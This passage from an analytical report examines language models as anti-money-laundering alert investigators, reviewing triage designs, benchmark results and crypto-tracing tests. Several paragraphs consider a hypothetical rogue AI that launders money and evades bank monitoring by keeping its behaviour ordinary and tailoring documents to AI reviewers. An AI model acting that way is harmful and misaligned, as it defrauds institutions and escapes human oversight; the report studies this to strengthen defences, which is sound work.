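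The public comment period closed in June, and the rule was still not final on 10 September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it. FinCEN proposes that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so banks are unlikely to benefit before late 2027. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not cover examiner training, changes to the FFIEC manual or better legal powers to share information. A bank that updates its models more often could therefore still face examiners working from the old manual.

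## Language models as investigators of alerts

Even a good detector produces alerts that somebody has to investigate, and some financial firms now give part of that work to language models. Unlike scoring payments, investigating an alert requires reading documents, weighing explanations and writing down reasons. Investigation may also be where a bank's AI is most like the adversary's, since both could run on the same general-purpose model.

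### What the AI receives and recommends

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes how a language model triages alerts. For each alert, the model receives the rule or score that raised it, the payments from the relevant period and the customer's due-diligence file. It also receives the bank's policies, guidance on typologies and, where available, notes on similar past cases. It then recommends dismissing the alert, continuing to monitor the customer, or escalating the case for deeper investigation.

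Suppose the alert concerns the small trading company that pays a supplier abroad. The AI might find that the payment fits the company's stated business, but the supplier is new and the file contains no invoice. It would have to cite a record for each point, state its confidence, and suggest a next step, such as asking for the invoice. Because the typology guidance comes with the case, the AI does not need to recall the red flags from its training.

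### The record it must leave

A bank has to be able to justify a decision to an examiner long after making it. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) uses invented data to show how to build an AI investigator that leaves a suitable record. The model can read the customer's profile and payments and run fixed checks for two warning patterns, but it cannot file a report. An ordinary program then checks that every payment the model cites exists. It also recalculates the figures, because the model can cite real payments and still make up their total.

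A qualified person decides whether drafting a report may begin. If that person rejects the analysis and the model revises it, the rejection stays on record.

The program accepts a finding only if it matches what the fixed checks have already computed. This prevents invented evidence, but it also stops the model from formally recording a pattern the checks do not cover. The model could mention such a pattern in its written summary, which the program does not fully check. A bank that copied this design closely would get better documentation of what its rules already detect, which would not help much against an adversary that knows the rules.

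Checking facts is also easier than checking judgement. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes a test of an anti-money-laundering assistant in Singapore. The testers compared the amounts, dates and names in the assistant's answers with the source data, but an answer could get all of these right and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Torres and colleagues found a similar gap. On artificial data, their system scored 0.98 for citation validity and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims, but its F1 score for escalation decisions was only 0.62. It still did better overall than the alternatives they tested.

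Torres and colleagues also change a fact in the case, for example by removing a payment to a high-risk counterparty, and check whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. A model that keeps citing the removed payment is not basing its explanation on the evidence. The system scored 0.76 on this test. A bank could use the same method to find decisions that depend on a single detail the customer could easily change.

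### Cases that nothing has flagged

An AI that investigates alerts can help only with cases that something else has already flagged. The Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) points out that monitoring cannot identify patterns in payments that never reach it. The AI would not see those payments either, and at TD Bank they made up most of the payment volume.

Let f be the chance that an illicit account raises an alert, and e the chance that the investigator then escalates it. The overall chance of escalation is:

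P(escalated) = f × e

If f is 5%, raising e from 60% to 90% increases the overall chance only from 3% to 4.5%. An adversary that knows the red flags will mainly try to reduce f, which a better investigator does not directly affect.

Cheaper investigation would have an indirect effect, though, by letting a bank use stricter rules. In the earlier invented example, halving the monthly limit gained the bank nothing because the extra false alerts weakened its other controls. If AI investigators handled those alerts, the chance that the adversary moving 1,000 units kept all its accounts would fall from 55% to 30%. The stricter limit would still make little difference to an adversary that needed to move only 50 units.

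A bank could also have an AI search accounts that have raised no alert, but false alarms would be a much bigger problem. Suppose the AI escalates 80% of illicit accounts and 10% of lawful ones. If it reviews only alerts and 5% of them concern illicit accounts, it escalates between two and three lawful accounts for each illicit one. If it searches all accounts and one in 1,000 is illicit, it escalates about 125 lawful accounts for each illicit one. Searching only the accounts that a pattern detector ranked as risky would reduce false alarms, but the AI would then miss any illicit account that the detector ranked too low.

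### How well models judge bank alerts

In December 2026, Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of how well language models investigate alerts. "L1" refers to the first level of review, where staff close routine alerts and pass the rest to more experienced investigators. Bretton sells AI services to banks for this work. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports results for 14 models on 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to correctly decide whether to escalate it and produce an accurate, defensible record.

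| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Attempts that matched the human analysts' decision | 65% |
| Attempts that also met the standard for the record | 28% |
| Average pass rate with ten or more counterparties | 13% |
| Cases that every model failed | 24 of 79 |

Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40% of the 79 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%. The gap between the top two is only two or three cases, so their order means little. Even a bank that knew in advance which model to use for each case could have passed at most 55 cases, or 70%.

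The pass rate does not measure how many criminals a model catches, so it does not support Randall's conclusion that "at best, AI catches less than half". A model can also pass by correctly closing an innocent customer's case, and it can fail despite escalating a guilty customer's case if its record of the case is poor. More than half of the attempts that matched the analysts' decision failed because of a poor record.

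Matching 65% of decisions may not be impressive either. If the only choice is whether to escalate or close a case, tossing a coin would match about 50% of decisions, and closing every case would match 80% if analysts closed 80% of them.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgement, and the rest came from errors with the data. Bretton's chief executive, Will Lawrence, said models "can identify warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion". Most of these models were therefore probably not limited by their knowledge of the red flags. An AI evader built on one of them could have the same trouble deciding which signs matter in a particular case.

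#### The analysts can be wrong too

Analysts' decisions are not ground truth, since an analyst may close an alert about a real criminal or escalate one about an honest customer. Let h be the chance that the analyst is right and m the chance that the model is right. If there are only two possible decisions and their errors are independent, then:

P(they agree) = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

The benchmark could understate the models' accuracy if analysts are sometimes wrong. A model that agrees with analysts 65% of the time is right 65% of the time if the analysts are always right, but 75% of the time if they are right 80% of the time.

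But models and analysts are likely to make some of the same errors, because they read the same files and rely on similar guidance. If a customer's false explanation convinced the analyst, a model that also accepted it would be scored as correct. This seriously weakens a test of how well models would handle an informed adversary, because the most important cases are the most likely to have fooled the analyst.

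#### Missed escalations and human review

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly escalated harmless activity. A bank that had people check only the escalated cases would never find the ones its AI had wrongly closed. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would at least show how often this happened. By contrast, people must review the work of Bretton's agents before any final decision, according to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*.

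People also have to notice when a well-written analysis is wrong. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. Long, tidy records could make this harder if reviewers take good documentation as a sign of good judgement.

#### Bretton's interest in the results

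In February 2026, Bretton AI (2026) said that AI workflows "excel at automating high-volume, repetitive L1 alert reviews" and that the harder second-level investigations needed human judgement. In its own later benchmark, the best general-purpose model failed most first-level cases. Both claims can be true because Bretton's product adds fixed rules, structured formats and human review to a language model. But Bretton benefits commercially if banks believe that a general-purpose model is not enough.

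Bretton AI also says that one client's escalations from first-level to enhanced review fell by about 95%, which may have saved senior analysts a lot of unnecessary work. The figure does not show that decisions improved, because a system that closed every alert would reduce escalations by 100%. Better evidence would be the number of closed cases that later proved to be illicit. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin independently validated Bretton's agents in a review that covered accuracy, stability and governance. That is more reassuring than a client story, but it does not show how the agents would do on the 79 cases.

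### Tracing stolen cryptocurrency

AMLBench, the test by Fu and colleagues, measures how well an agent can follow money after a crime has been discovered. Its 24 cases are cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers in total. The agent starts with between one and 93 known transfers. It can look up an account's activity, search for other transfers and follow funds when the holder exchanges one asset for another. It then submits the transfers it considers part of the case, and the researchers compare them with labels from earlier studies.

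GPT-6 Astra investigated each case once, using at most 50 rounds of queries. In the table, *precision* is the share of submitted transfers that were labeled relevant, and *recall* is the share of transfers labeled relevant that the agent submitted.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| ATO | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65% |
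| Bybit | 199,518 | 94% | 1% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 85% | 0.4% |
| Average of all 24 cases | 28,814 | 81% | 60% |

The average recall of 60% gives every case equal weight. Across all cases combined, the agent found fewer than 2% of the relevant transfers, because three huge cases contain 98% of them and it missed nearly all of those. In the ATO case, it found every relevant transfer only because it submitted 333 of the 334 transfers on record, so it hardly distinguished relevant transfers from irrelevant ones.

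On average, the agent's queries returned 85% of a case's relevant transfers, so in most cases the agent did not submit many that it had seen. Some omissions were harmless. In one case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that it saw but did not submit had a value of zero. In the largest cases, the agent never saw most of the relevant transfers. It stopped working on the Upbit case after 34 rounds, with 16 left, although it had seen less than 1% of the relevant transfers.

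Fu and colleagues also compared four OpenAI models on the Bybit theft. All four had a precision of at least 87%, and none saw more than about 2% of the relevant transfers. Astra submitted 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while each of the others submitted less than 5%. Investigators could therefore receive very different amounts of evidence from two models with similar access to it.

Despite these results, a criminal with hundreds of thousands of transfers could still be caught. Police may need only one transfer that leads to an identifiable person, and the agent found new addresses in 23 of the 24 cases. The agent also needed no permission to follow money from one account to the next, whereas a bank investigator usually cannot see where money goes after it reaches another bank.

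But the test makes the investigator's job easier in other ways. The records do not change during an investigation, so the thief cannot react. The agent also never has to decide whether a crime happened. Fu and colleagues suggest that existing monitoring systems could supply the first alert, but a rogue AI that earned its money lawfully might never trigger one, and there would be no theft to start tracing from.

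### Does the same model help both sides equally?

Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime* (2025), a study based on responses from 125 financial institutions, quotes a chief compliance officer who thinks banks need "the same kinds of technologies" as the criminals attacking them. That seems sensible, but having the same technology would not necessarily make banks and criminals evenly matched, because their tasks differ.

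| | Evader | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A plausible story that keeps the account open | A correct decision with a defensible record |
| Workload | Its own accounts | Every alert, most of them about lawful customers |
| Information | Knows what its payments are really for, but not how the bank will judge them | Knows the bank's records and policies, but not what the payments are really for |
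| Consequences of an error | Loss of an account, and perhaps discovery | A missed criminal or a wrongly suspected customer |

The evader's story only has to be about as convincing as the explanations that honest customers give, many of which are vague or poorly documented. Suppose 9,500 honest customers explain their alerts, and the evader's story is more convincing than 80% of their explanations. An investigator who judged stories only by how convincing they were would have to reject 7,600 honest customers to reject the evader.

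The investigator therefore has to compare the story with evidence the customer does not control, such as company records, the supplier's own account or another bank's report. Imitation also worked much less well in the simulated card fraud when the detector had such information. A more capable language model may spot contradictions better, but it cannot compare the story with records the bank does not have.

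The investigator must also meet a documentation standard that does not apply to the evader. In Bretton's test, this requirement reduced the share of successful attempts from 65% to 28%. A model could therefore look much weaker as an investigator than as an evader, even if its judgement were equally good in both roles. An adversary may also tailor its documents to an AI reviewer, and OpenAI recommends testing such systems on adversarial cases.

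But the bank does not have to prove a crime, so one important gap in a story could be enough for it to file a report.

The evader also has to predict the investigator's decision, which seems to be hard for current models. In Bretton's test, the models disagreed with the analysts 35% of the time, even though they could see the bank's case and an evader could not. However, an evader could avoid difficult cases by keeping its behaviour very ordinary, so it might not need to predict every decision well. This would limit what it could do with the account.

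Safeguards should hinder the evader more than the investigator, because developers train models to refuse criminal requests. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the models of the time gave minimal practical help with complex crime. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, gave substantially more help in versions without safeguards. The study tested how models respond to people's requests, so it is weak evidence of what a rogue AI would do for its own purposes. It also covered only text, and the institute notes that many new fraud methods use AI-generated images, audio or video.

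No published test appears to have used the same model as both evader and investigator, working against each other. Such a test would need to include honest customers with weak explanations, because an investigator could otherwise score well by distrusting everyone. It would also need to measure whether human analysts do better with the AI's help than without it.

After a first review, an account holder still has to keep a false story consistent with new payments, while the bank can recheck old records with a better model. If the story had a 90% chance of passing each of 12 independent monthly reviews, it would have only a 28% chance of passing them all. Repeated reviews of the same file by the same model would be far from independent, since the model could accept the story each time for the same reason. New evidence, such as information from the supplier's bank, would make a later review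 a stronger test.
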